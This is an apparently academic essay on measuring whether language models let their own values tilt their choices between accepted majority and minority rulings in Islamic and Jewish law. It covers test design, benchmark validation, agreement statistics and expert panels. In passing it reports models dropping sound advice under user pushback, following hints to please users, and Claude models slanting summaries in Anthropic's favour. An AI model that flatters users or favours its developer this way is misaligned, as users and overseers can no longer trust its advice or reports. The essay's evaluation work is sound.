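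The model may also have learned its default opinion from the web simply because that opinion is common there. To separate values from frequency, the tester needs questions where the common opinion differs from the one the model's values favour. The tester can label the favoured opinion using the model's stated preferences, as was done for leisure activities, or could use the eight commitments that Kadous and colleagues drew from their transcripts. One of these is treating distance as a proper remedy for a strained relationship, so an opinion that excused a son from visiting a harsh father would count as favoured even if few websites mentioned it. Kadous and colleagues leave labelling their own dilemmas this way to future work.

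The example also compares different questions, and the minority opinions in one group might be better known or better argued. Betley and colleagues avoid this problem by changing one detail of a single question. A tester could do the same by writing a page about an unnamed school that holds two opinions, then a second version that swaps which is the relied-upon opinion and which is the minority one. A model that follows the page will reverse its ruling, while one that leans toward the same opinion in both versions is responding to the opinion's content rather than its standing. This test may be too easy for strong models, in which case the page would have to be longer and indicate each opinion's standing less plainly.

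Atif and colleagues found lower scores in Arabic for every model they tested, so the tester should ask all 200 questions in each relevant language and compare the gaps rather than overall accuracy, which can drop without changing the gap. If the gap appears only in English, the likely cause is English-language material. The results should list refusals in a separate column, because a model that declined most of the Arabic questions, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did, would leave a small and probably unrepresentative set of answers.

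A hint about which answer the user wants can also change a model's ruling, just as models sometimes go along with a false premise. "Do I really have to fast while travelling?" suggests that the user hopes the answer is no. Each question therefore needs a neutral version, one that suggests the user hopes for permission and one that suggests the user hopes for a prohibition. If a model follows the hint equally in both directions, it is pleasing the user, and the gap under neutral wording measures any leaning that the hints don't explain.

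Naming the school may not protect the answer from pressure. In FaithfulBench, models that were told the user's faith and gave good advice at first abandoned that advice, at least partly, in 17% of conversations after the user pushed back. Supplying the guide helped much more. Kadous and colleagues compared pairs of conversations with the same model and dilemma in which users asked for their religion to be set aside. In 424 pairs, the model kept to its advice with the guide but not with only the one-line statement of faith, while the reverse happened in 54. The tester should combine the hints with the supplied texts, because the texts may reduce both the model's ignorance and the effect of a hint.

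Stable answers don't rule out value leakage. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments made its verdicts more consistent when the order of the material changed. But the model also accepted the user's framing more often after this training, and its accuracy on a test about the morals of fables fell. A test that only shuffled the answer options would have shown the improvement and missed both problems.

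Retrieval is another possible cause, because a chatbot that searches the web may repeat whatever site it finds. Omran and colleagues point out that large, busy sites such as Islamweb are likely to turn up in searches because they are visible, whatever their authority. They also describe a fatwa system that makes fewer things up because it draws on archives such as those of Egypt's Dar al-Ifta. This improves accuracy, but a user who asked for the Maliki position might still get a modern institution's ruling. To test for the effect of retrieval, the tester can run the questions with search switched off, then with a fixed library that covers both opinions equally. If the gap appears only with open web search, the tester should check the retrieved pages before attributing it to the model's values.

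*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports that AI systems gave differing rulings on music but similar, moderate advice about what to do when scholars disagree. It attributes both patterns to the sources the systems learn from or look up. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether the patterns come from training data, retrieval or the systems' values. Comparing the runs with and without search would distinguish these causes.

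### When the school itself favours leniency

The strongest objection is that the school itself may teach leniency. Halakha, for example, is usually lenient in doubts about rabbinic law, and Muslim jurists use the maxim that hardship brings ease to justify concessions for travellers and the sick. If a model's default is usually the lenient opinion, a model that had properly learned these principles would give minority opinions more often in the group where the example counts them as suspicious. The gap would then reflect good training in the law, and the premise that both groups of minority opinions have equally good claims would be false.

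The objection works only where the school's principles favour leniency, and they often don't. Jewish law resolves the same doubt differently depending on whether a duty comes from the Torah or from the rabbis. A Jew who can't remember whether he said grace after a full meal says it again, because the Torah requires it, but if he can't remember whether he said the blessing before eating a piece of fruit, he doesn't repeat it, because the rabbis instituted it. Omran and colleagues mention the Islamic principle of *sadd al-dhara'i'*, which forbids a lawful act that may lead to an unlawful one and has particular weight in the Maliki school. Malikis use it to forbid selling goods on credit and buying them back for a lower cash price, since the two sales can disguise a loan at interest.

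The tester can therefore divide the questions by which opinion the school's own rules favor. Suppose that in the 100 invented questions where the minority opinion is the default, it is also always the more lenient one. The table shows two models that would each have produced the original 30%.

| | School's rules favour leniency (50 questions) | School's rules favour strictness (50 questions) | Total |
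|---|---|---|---|
| Model A gives the lenient minority opinion | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Model B gives the lenient minority opinion | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Model A is lenient or strict as the school requires, so its gap looks like legal knowledge. Model B is equally lenient in both columns, and the principle of easing hardship can't explain its 15 lenient answers in the right column. If Model B gave the minority opinion on 5 of 50 comparable questions where the relied-upon opinion was its default, the gap on strict questions alone would still be 20 points, with an interval from about 5 to 35.

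Another check is to use questions on which the model's default is stricter than the school's position. For example, the model might favour a minority opinion that requires more consent for a marriage than the school's standard ruling does. A model following the school's general preference for leniency would avoid such opinions, while one whose own values were leaking would favour them. If the model favours its default whether that makes the law looser or stricter, the school's preference for leniency is a poor explanation of its choices.

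A drawback of this answer is that someone has to decide which opinion the school's rules favor in each case, and jurists disagree about that too, as later rabbis did over Isserles's rule on heavy loss. The tester should use only the questions on which the school's scholars agree on this, even if that leaves far fewer than 200.

### Whether a model may choose at all

The pattern argument concerns only how a model chooses between two accepted opinions, and it rests on the assumption that the model may choose. Many jurists would reject that assumption, because only a jurist of sufficient rank may depart from the relied-upon position.

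Omran and colleagues compare language models with four kinds of jurist.

| Jurist | Task | How models compare |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Analyses the law's concepts and principles | They partly simulate the work |
| Mufti | Rules for a particular person's circumstances | Inadequate |
| Jurist of preference | Weighs competing opinions within a school and identifies the stronger | Unsatisfactory |
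| Muqallid | Follows established positions | They recall far more, but do not check it independently |

Choosing between a relied-upon and a minority opinion is a job for a jurist of preference, or for a mufti who knows the questioner's need. According to Omran and colleagues, models can list a school's opinions but do not rank them, because they treat everything they have memorised as equally plausible unless prompted otherwise. Omran and colleagues conclude that models should serve as supervised research tools and leave rulings to qualified jurists.

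The study qualitatively reviews earlier work and includes no new tests of models. Its clearest numbers come from inheritance law, where the rules are mostly arithmetic. In a 2025 evaluation, leading models scored above 90% and open models adapted to Arabic scored below 50%. Neither figure measures whether a model can tell a school's stronger opinion from its weaker one. The claim that models treat all texts as equally plausible is probably too strong, since the best models usually pick the named school's ruling in IslamicMMLU. But the wrong options in that benchmark are mostly other schools' rulings, so it does not test whether models can rank opinions within a school. The 200 questions would test this before anyone calculated a gap.

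The argument about context is stronger. Omran and colleagues quote the Maliki jurist al-Qarafi, who told muftis to ask a stranger about the customs of his own land and to rule by those customs, regardless of what the muftis' books said. A model can ask such questions, as GPT-5 did when Brand wanted it to be his rabbi, but it can't easily verify the answers, and the questioner may not know which facts matter. Omran and colleagues also count taking responsibility for a ruling as part of a jurist's job, and a model doesn't take that responsibility.

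*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from the models' errors instead of the jurists' ranks. It proposes six categories of failure, each of which pairs a concept from classical jurisprudence with a known type of machine-learning failure and includes criteria for testing it. The paper presents fiqh as a good testing ground because of its chains of transmission, codified schools, grades of certainty and scholarly authority. It was probably part of the workshop described in ICML's *The 6th Muslims in ML (MusIML) Workshop* (2026), which reviewed submissions but has no formal proceedings.

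The taxonomy is a research agenda and doesn't measure how often models fail in each way. Its approach suits value leakage fairly well, because the paper connects fiqh with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A grader can't judge calibration or leakage from one answer. A category for leakage would therefore need a criterion that applies to a set of answers, each of which may be legitimate. A grader who marked each answer separately as a failure or a success would mark all 200 in the example as successes.

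A model could avoid choosing by reporting every accepted opinion. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to show that several authoritative opinions exist and to label each with its school, instead of merging them into one answer. Omran and colleagues see a drawback in the related practice of giving users a set of sources. They compare a chatbot that does this to a mufti who recites several sources and lets the questioner decide. That leaves the choice to a muqallid, who may simply take the easiest answer.

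The most defensible reply gives the relied-upon opinion as the school's ruling, mentions any accepted minority opinion with its standing and conditions, and refers the questioner to a mufti or posek to decide whether he meets those conditions. A model needs no rank as a jurist to do this, because it is reporting opinions rather than issuing a ruling. Stating the conditions also meets Judah Minz's requirement for lenient rulings.

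Values can still leak into a report of this kind. Betley and colleagues had a user ask for research papers to help him decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. The model only had to summarise the literature, but Claude models described it as more favourable to leaving when the new job was at Anthropic than when the current job was. A model that lists opinions likewise chooses which to put first, how much to write about each and whether to include its conditions. The tester can count how often the model puts the minority opinion first or omits its conditions, and calculate the gap from the counts.

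### Statistics from audits of ideological shift

Researchers have also built general tools for detecting changes in a model's outlook. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, test whether a chatbot's answers on a sensitive topic have changed between two dates. Their method works as follows:

1. Put the same questions to the chatbot several times on each date.
2. Convert every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the vectors for each date.
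3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two dates many times, recalculating the similarity each time.
5. Report a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a similarity as low as the real one.

The experiment simulated a change by altering the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave, for example by adding that it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible. The test classified 95% of the religious cases correctly for GPT-4o and 98% for Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-4o, it missed 4 of the 77 altered cases and raised a false alarm in 1 of the 23 unaltered ones.

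The statistic can't detect value leakage, because a low similarity shows only that the answers changed, not whether they became more lenient, stricter or just longer. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even a typing error in the hidden instructions can set off the test. They tried it only on changes to those instructions, so its performance after retraining is unknown. The test also compares a model's answers with its own earlier answers, so a model that had leaked the same values since its release would pass.

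The tester can apply the same shuffling to the 200-question example by keeping the model's answers fixed and randomly reassigning which 100 questions count as having a minority default. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would produce a gap of 20 points or more in that direction. This tests significance without the approximation behind the confidence interval, which becomes unreliable when the counts are small. A team that had already measured a model's gap could also run the original test after each update, and repeat all 200 questions only when the answers had changed.

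## How expert adherents judge whether a ruling is within range

Before measuring how a model chooses between two opinions, a tester has to confirm that the school accepts both. Books show that an opinion exists, but only people who rule or teach within the school can say whether a scholar could still give it as the school's ruling. Their answer depends on how the tester asks the question.

### Three questions about one answer

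Suppose a model tells an Orthodox Ashkenazi Jew that he may eat peanuts at Passover, and a tester shows this ruling to an Orthodox Ashkenazi rabbi. The rabbi follows Moshe Feinstein's view that the custom of avoiding legumes does not cover peanuts. He gives a different answer to each of three questions.

| Question | What it measures | The rabbi's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Own ruling: do you rule this way? | One scholar's view | Yes |
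| Standard ruling: does your school ordinarily rule this way? | The relied-upon position | No, most of his colleagues tell people to avoid peanuts |
| Range: could a competent scholar of your school rule this way? | The legitimate range | Yes, for someone whose family has no custom of avoiding them |

A tester would mark the model right after asking only for the rabbi's own ruling, but wrong after asking only for the standard ruling. Asking whether the ruling is within range shows that the model gave an acceptable ruling but left out the condition attached to it.

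Scholars readily say how they themselves would rule, but their rulings can change while the school stays the same. In *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, Fazal describes a Hanafi mufti in twentieth-century South Asia who first held that using a loudspeaker invalidates the prayer. He later allowed loudspeakers while discouraging them, and he reasoned by Hanafi methods both times. If a model had ruled the prayer valid, he would have marked it wrong before he changed his mind and right afterward.

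The standard-ruling question is easier to settle, because people can agree on what the standard is even when they dislike it. Jacob Emden wanted to abolish the custom of avoiding legumes, but he never denied that Ashkenazi Jews had it. The Islamic benchmarks store the standard ruling as the answer.

The range question asks a scholar to vouch for a ruling that he may think mistaken, so some scholars will give their own view instead. It probably helps to ask all three questions in the order of the table, so that the scholar has already recorded his disagreement. The tester should also ask for any conditions and for a jurist, text or principle of the school that supports the ruling. If a rabbi writes "Feinstein", for example, other people can check that source.

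### What people have checked so far

For the three large Islamic benchmarks, no one was asked whether a ruling was within range. Human checkers reviewed the test questions or checked whether a model's answer matched the stored one.

| Benchmark | Checkers | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicMMLU | One professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar | 213 test questions with their answers | Approved 207, asked for small changes to three, rejected three |
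| FiqhQA | Two annotators for each language | 96 model answers, against the reference answers | Agreement (alpha) of 0.82 in English and 0.69 in Arabic |
| IslamicLegalBench | Two experts in Islamic law | 140 model answers, against the reference answers | Agreement (kappa) of 0.73 on scores |

The Al-Azhar professor reviewed 213 questions and rejected three, which shows that the questions are mostly sound, but he never saw a model's answer. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that several reviewers would have been better than one. His rejection rate of 1.4% would mean about 56 bad questions among the 4,000 on fiqh, though with a sample of this size the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 160.

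Experts had a larger role in IslamicLegalBench. An associate professor of law extracted the source questions and answers for all seven schools, judged each task's difficulty, and supervised the conversion into test items. Elmahjub and colleagues did not have a second person repeat the extraction, reasoning that the material came directly from authoritative books.

Extraction still takes judgement, as the benchmark's *salam* question shows. The reference answer lists six conditions that the contract must state, then adds that the seller must receive the price before the parties separate and that neither party may dispose of what he is owed before taking possession of it. One of the benchmark's trick questions gives the number of conditions as eight, and a model that accepts this number fails. The distinction between what a contract must state and what the parties must do is defensible, but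 a model that counts the two added requirements as conditions would also reach eight. A second reader trained in Hanafi law could have said whether a Hanafi teacher would fail a student for that answer.

The two experts who graded answers joined later and saw only the harder tasks. They worked from a written manual, without seeing each other's marks or those of the model judge, o3. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, both knew Arabic and English and had a good command of Islamic legal reasoning.

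Atif and colleagues treat the FiqhQA annotators' marks as expert judgements but don't describe the annotators' training, so it is hard to tell how qualified they are. They call the sample a tenth of the outputs, but six models each answered 960 questions, giving 5,760 answers. If the sample contained only 96 answers, the annotators checked less than 2% of the total.

None of the three papers reports which schools its checkers belong to. Some scholars train in more than one school, but two graders who each belong to one can represent at most two of the seven in IslamicLegalBench. The Al-Azhar professor probably belongs to only one of the four schools he reviewed. Most of this checking was therefore probably done by people outside the school in question, however learned they were.

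### What the agreement figures mean

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often graders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the grades at random among the answers. Alpha is 1 when graders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. By the usual convention, which Atif and colleagues follow, an alpha of 0.8 or more is reliable, and one from 0.667 up to 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions.

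FiqhQA's sample had 48 answers in each language. If the annotators marked answers only as right or wrong, and about half were right, *D*<sub>e</sub> would be about 0.5. Alphas of 0.82 for English and 0.69 for Arabic would then mean that they disagreed on four or five of the English answers and seven or eight of the Arabic ones, so the difference between the two languages could be only three answers.

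The correction for chance matters most when nearly every answer gets the same mark. If a second professor had also rejected three of the 213 IslamicMMLU questions, but a different three, the two would have agreed on 207 questions, or 97%, yet alpha would have been −0.01. They would have agreed only because both approved nearly everything, with no shared view of what makes a question bad. A panel that judged mostly uncontroversial rulings could show misleadingly high agreement for the same reason.

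GPT-4o's average alpha with the FiqhQA annotators was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, nearly as high as the annotators' agreement with each other. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Atif and colleagues also tried as a judge, scored 0.73 and 0.46. These figures make GPT-4o a reasonable choice, though its Arabic figure is only just above the lower limit.

IslamicLegalBench used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, based on how often each grader gives each mark. On scores, the model judge had kappas of 0.78 and 0.84 with the two experts, both higher than the experts' 0.73 with each other. The model's scores may have fallen between those of two experts who erred in opposite directions, or the model may have followed the manual more literally than either expert. Elmahjub and colleagues also restate an average kappa of 0.816 as 81.6% agreement, but kappa discounts chance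 agreement, so the actual share of matching marks must have been higher.

All these figures measure agreement about whether one text matches another. If a model gave a genuine Maliki minority opinion and both annotators marked it wrong because it differed from the reference, their agreement would raise alpha. Alpha could therefore be 1 even if every grader were wrong about what Malikis may hold.

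### Seven scholars and one minority opinion

In a hypothetical panel, seven Maliki scholars read a model's answer and vote on whether it is within their school's range. The answer gives a lenient opinion that a twelfth-century Maliki held and later Malikis set aside.

| Scholar | Own ruling? | Standard ruling? | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a state fatwa office | No | No | No |
| Family court judge | No | No | No |
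| Seminary teacher | No | No | No |
| Teacher of legal theory | No | No | No |
| Editor of Maliki manuscripts | No | No | Yes |
| Mufti of a provincial town | No | No | Yes, in need |
| Mufti serving Muslims in Europe | Yes, in need | No | Yes, in need |

All seven adherents agree that this is not the standard ruling, and only one would give it. They split three to four on whether it is within range, so the verdict depends on how many votes the tester requires.

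A majority is the obvious threshold, but a school may have reasons for a lower one. The Conservative law committee requires six votes out of 25, which is closest to two on a panel of seven. A tester who wants to be sure that nobody in the school would object could require all seven.

Suppose the tester gives two of the seats to reform-minded Malikis who both accept the opinion. If they replace two scholars who had voted yes, nothing changes. The table shows the other two possibilities.

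| Votes required | Original panel (3 yes) | Replacing one yes and one no (4 yes) | Replacing two who voted no (5 yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Within range | Within range | Within range |
| Four (a majority) | Outside | Within range | Within range |
| Five (two-thirds) | Outside | Outside | Within range |
| Seven | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Two appointments reverse the majority verdict on the same answer for the same school. The effect on a model's score could be large. Suppose the original panel judges 100 answers and accepts 60 unanimously, 10 by five votes and 20 by three, and the last 10 get no votes. The model's answers are within range 90% of the time if two votes suffice, 70% if a majority is needed and 60% if the panel must be unanimous.

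A panel of seven is also small. If 40% of all qualified Malikis accepted the opinion, a panel of seven drawn at random would still have a majority in favour 29% of the time. A vote of three out of seven is compatible with anywhere from about 10% to 82% of the school accepting it. A larger panel would help, but few testers could afford 50 muftis. It is therefore sensible to publish the count with each scholar's reasons and let readers apply their own threshold.

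A low alpha on the standard-ruling question suggests that someone has misread the answer or doesn't know the school. On the range question, it may instead mean that the school is divided, which is what the tester wanted to find out. To distinguish division from error, the tester can show each scholar some of the same answers again a month later. If the scholars repeat their own verdicts but still differ from one another, they are disagreeing about the law. Any who contradict themselves are guessing or found the question unclear.

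### Who belongs on the panel

The case for using institutional gatekeepers as panellists, such as muftis of recognised fatwa offices and judges of rabbinical courts, is that the range depends on competent scholars, and communities certify competence through institutions. Believers also act on these people's rulings, so an answer that all of them reject is of little practical use to those under their authority. Selecting panellists by office also makes it harder for a tester to choose them to get a particular result.

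Many muftis would claim the job of checking AI rulings for themselves. Fazal reports that Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazeer Ayyad, said at a Dar al-Ifta conference in August 2025 that fatwa councils, not technology companies, should supervise AI systems that issue fatwas. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, also wants qualified scholars to vet what AI produces on religious matters.

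But holding office is an imperfect sign of competence. The mufti of Chad told the same Egyptian conference that people today understand a mufti to be a state-appointed jurist. A panel of such muftis would partly reflect governments' preferences. If all seven trained at one seminary and answer to one ministry, their judgments would also not be independent.

The argument for including dissenting adherents is that gatekeepers who choose the panel can determine its finding in advance. If the Orthodox organisations that oppose ordaining women chose the panel, they would leave out supporters of Yeshivat Maharat, which ordains women. The panel would then find that no Orthodox scholar accepts the practice, but only because those who accept it had been excluded.

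Some dissenting positions have also been adopted later. Golinkin permitted legumes at Passover 26 years before the Conservative committee in North America did. A panel of North American officeholders in 1990 might well have put his ruling outside the range. The Mishnah's first reason for recording individual opinions is that a later court may wish to rely on them, which supports asking the people who hold them.

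Fazal traces how the standard for a competent mufti has changed. Jurists up to the eleventh century required a mufti to be a full mujtahid. Al-Amidi, writing after them, accepted someone who could derive rulings by his school's method. Ibn al-Salah then allowed a mere muqallid to give fatwas where nobody better was available, and by the middle of the thirteenth century this had become common. Ibn Daqiq al-Id defended the change by arguing that the old requirement caused too much difficulty. A panel that applied the eleventh-century rule today would struggle to find enough qualified members.

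How to treat a dissenter's vote depends on whether the dissenter departs from the school's usual rulings or from its method. A scholar who reaches an unusual ruling by the school's own method is still judging whether it falls within the school's range. One who accepts a ruling because modern life demands it, and would do so even if no Maliki text supported it, is saying what the school ought to become. Written reasons help to separate the two. In the example, if the two reform-minded members cite the twelfth-century jurist and the conditions for following a weak opinion, their votes should count as much as anyone's. If they cite only fairness, a reader can discount their votes and return to the original count.

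This won't satisfy everyone, since members of a school also disagree about its method. A panel that included Joel Roth would draw different boundaries from a panel of the rabbis who outvoted him in 2006, and each could argue that the other had misunderstood Conservative law.

A strict minority, such as the pious Sephardi Jews who avoid rice at Passover, has as much claim to a place on the panel as a lenient one. If the tester adds only reform-minded members, the panel will judge more of the lenient answers to be within range but still exclude the strict ones. A model that drifted toward permissive rulings would then look more faithful than it is.

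A defensible procedure would set the criteria for choosing panel members before anyone sees the answers. Each member should have trained in the school's texts, rule or teach within the school, and accept its method as binding on their own rulings. The tester should ignore candidates' opinions on the disputed questions. The tester can then publish the votes of officeholders and other members separately, so that readers who trust only one group can use its count.

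Some questions also require experts who aren't jurists. Muftis now consult biomedical scientists about organ transplants and stem cells because a ruling requires accurate facts, and the scholar Mohammed Ghaly coined the term "co-muftis" for these scientists. A doctor could tell the Maliki panel what a treatment does to a fasting patient, but only the Malikis would vote on whether a Maliki may permit it.

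### Whether a machine's words can be a ruling

Many muftis and rabbis would object to evaluating a language model's answers as rulings, because they hold that a ruling's standing depends on who gives it. In their view, a machine's answer is not a ruling even if the wording is exactly right.

Shawqi Allam, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, presented a paper on AI and fatwas to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in 2025. According to Fazal's summary, Allam permits muftis to use AI for research when they prepare a fatwa but forbids them to hand the job to a robot. He argues that a robot can't understand the particular case, place it under the right legal heading, tell whether the fatwa applies generally, or take account of time, place and custom. Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organisation, also forbids chatbots to issue fatwas, according to Elmahjub and colleagues.

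Allam's reasons concern what AI systems are able to do, so better systems could weaken them. In *When algorithms pretend to issue fatwas*, Alghifari, Artalim Zaim and colleagues (2026) asked six AI platforms about *tayammum* in the four Sunni schools. *Tayammum* is the ablution with clean earth that replaces washing when there is no water. All six platforms made errors, but the results from the specialised systems showed that accuracy is technically achievable with curated data.

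Another part of the objection would apply even if a model's rulings were always accurate. Alghifari and colleagues say that Islamic legal authority requires authentication through *sanad*, the chain of teachers through whom a scholar received his learning. Al-Nawawi's qualifications for a mufti include being an adult Muslim, trustworthy and free of the causes of sin. Atif and colleagues add that *ijtihad*, the jurist's effort to derive a ruling, literally means striving to one's utmost, and they cite a hadith in which a jurist who sincerely tries and errs still earns a reward. On this view, a machine's output can't be a proper act of jurisprudence even when it is correct, though a human's ruling can be one even when it is mistaken.

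Rabbis have a close parallel in *shimush*, the apprenticeship in which a student watches an experienced rabbi decide real cases. One sage in the Talmud calls someone an ignoramus if he has learned the texts but never served scholars in this way. Some rabbis also believe that Heaven helps a posek who rules sincerely. In a story about Yechezkel Landau, the rabbi of Prague from 1754 to 1793, rivals gave him a set of invented cases to embarrass him, and he got one wrong. He replied that the case could not be real, because Heaven helps only when someone actually needs a ruling. A rabbi who takes this seriously wouldn't regard his own answers to a benchmark's invented questions as rulings, and would be even less likely to regard a model's answers that way.

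A scholar can grade what an answer says without granting authority to whoever produced it. Seminary teachers do this whenever they mark an examination. A student who correctly writes out the Maliki position on an absent person's funeral gets the mark without gaining a mufti's authority. Allam's position depends on the same distinction, because a mufti who uses AI for research has to judge whether what it found is right, and he can do so only if its answers can be right or wrong regardless of its authority. The academy's demand for vetting rests on the same assumption.

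The Maliki jurist al-Qarafi offers some support both for judging a ruling by its content and for judging it by who issued it. He compared the mufti to a translator who conveys his patron's meaning to people who don't understand the language, and other people who know the language can check a translation. But he also classed the fatwa as a kind of report, and Muslims judge a report partly by the reporter's character, which is why hadith scholars examined narrators as well as texts.

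The reply works for reports of a school's general rulings. It fails, at least in part, in four kinds of case.

Whether a ruling is within range can depend on the seniority of the scholar who issues it, as it does with weak opinions in the Hanafi school. In such cases, graders can't judge an unattributed ruling until the tester tells them whose ruling to imagine it is.

Some rulings depend on the circumstances of the person asking. "You may rely on the lenient opinion, because your need is great enough" is a judgement about someone's life, so a panel can't look up the right answer in a book. If the panel hasn't questioned the person, it can say only that a mufti might reach this conclusion after doing so. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot avoids much of the problem by giving only fatwas that scholars have already verified and connecting people to a live scholar for anything else.

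Some religious rulings take effect only when an authorized person or body issues them. Levin and Reisner's responsum on legumes became an official Conservative position when the committee voted to approve it. If a model had written the same text a month earlier, it would not have stated an official position. Similarly, a judge's decree can end a marriage, but the same words recited by a bystander have no legal effect. A model can't perform such acts, but a grader can check whether it reports them accurately.

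A developer whose chatbot scored 95% with a panel of seven muftis would be tempted to advertise it as approved by muftis, and users could take the score as permission to stop consulting scholars. Abdelaal and colleagues discourage using their results to market AI systems as authoritative Islamic advisers, but developers don't have to comply. Muftis who foresee this may decline to join a panel. Those who agree would then tend to be the scholars most comfortable with AI, and they may also judge the rulings differently from their colleagues.

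Fazal objects instead that the muftis themselves pay too much attention to content. They ask whether AI's output is accurate, permissible or harmful, and he thinks they should ask what juristic reasoning is and why it has to remain a human practice within a community. A panel could partly address his objection by grading a model's stated reasons as well as its ruling, but it could not grade whether anyone had taken responsibility for the answer.
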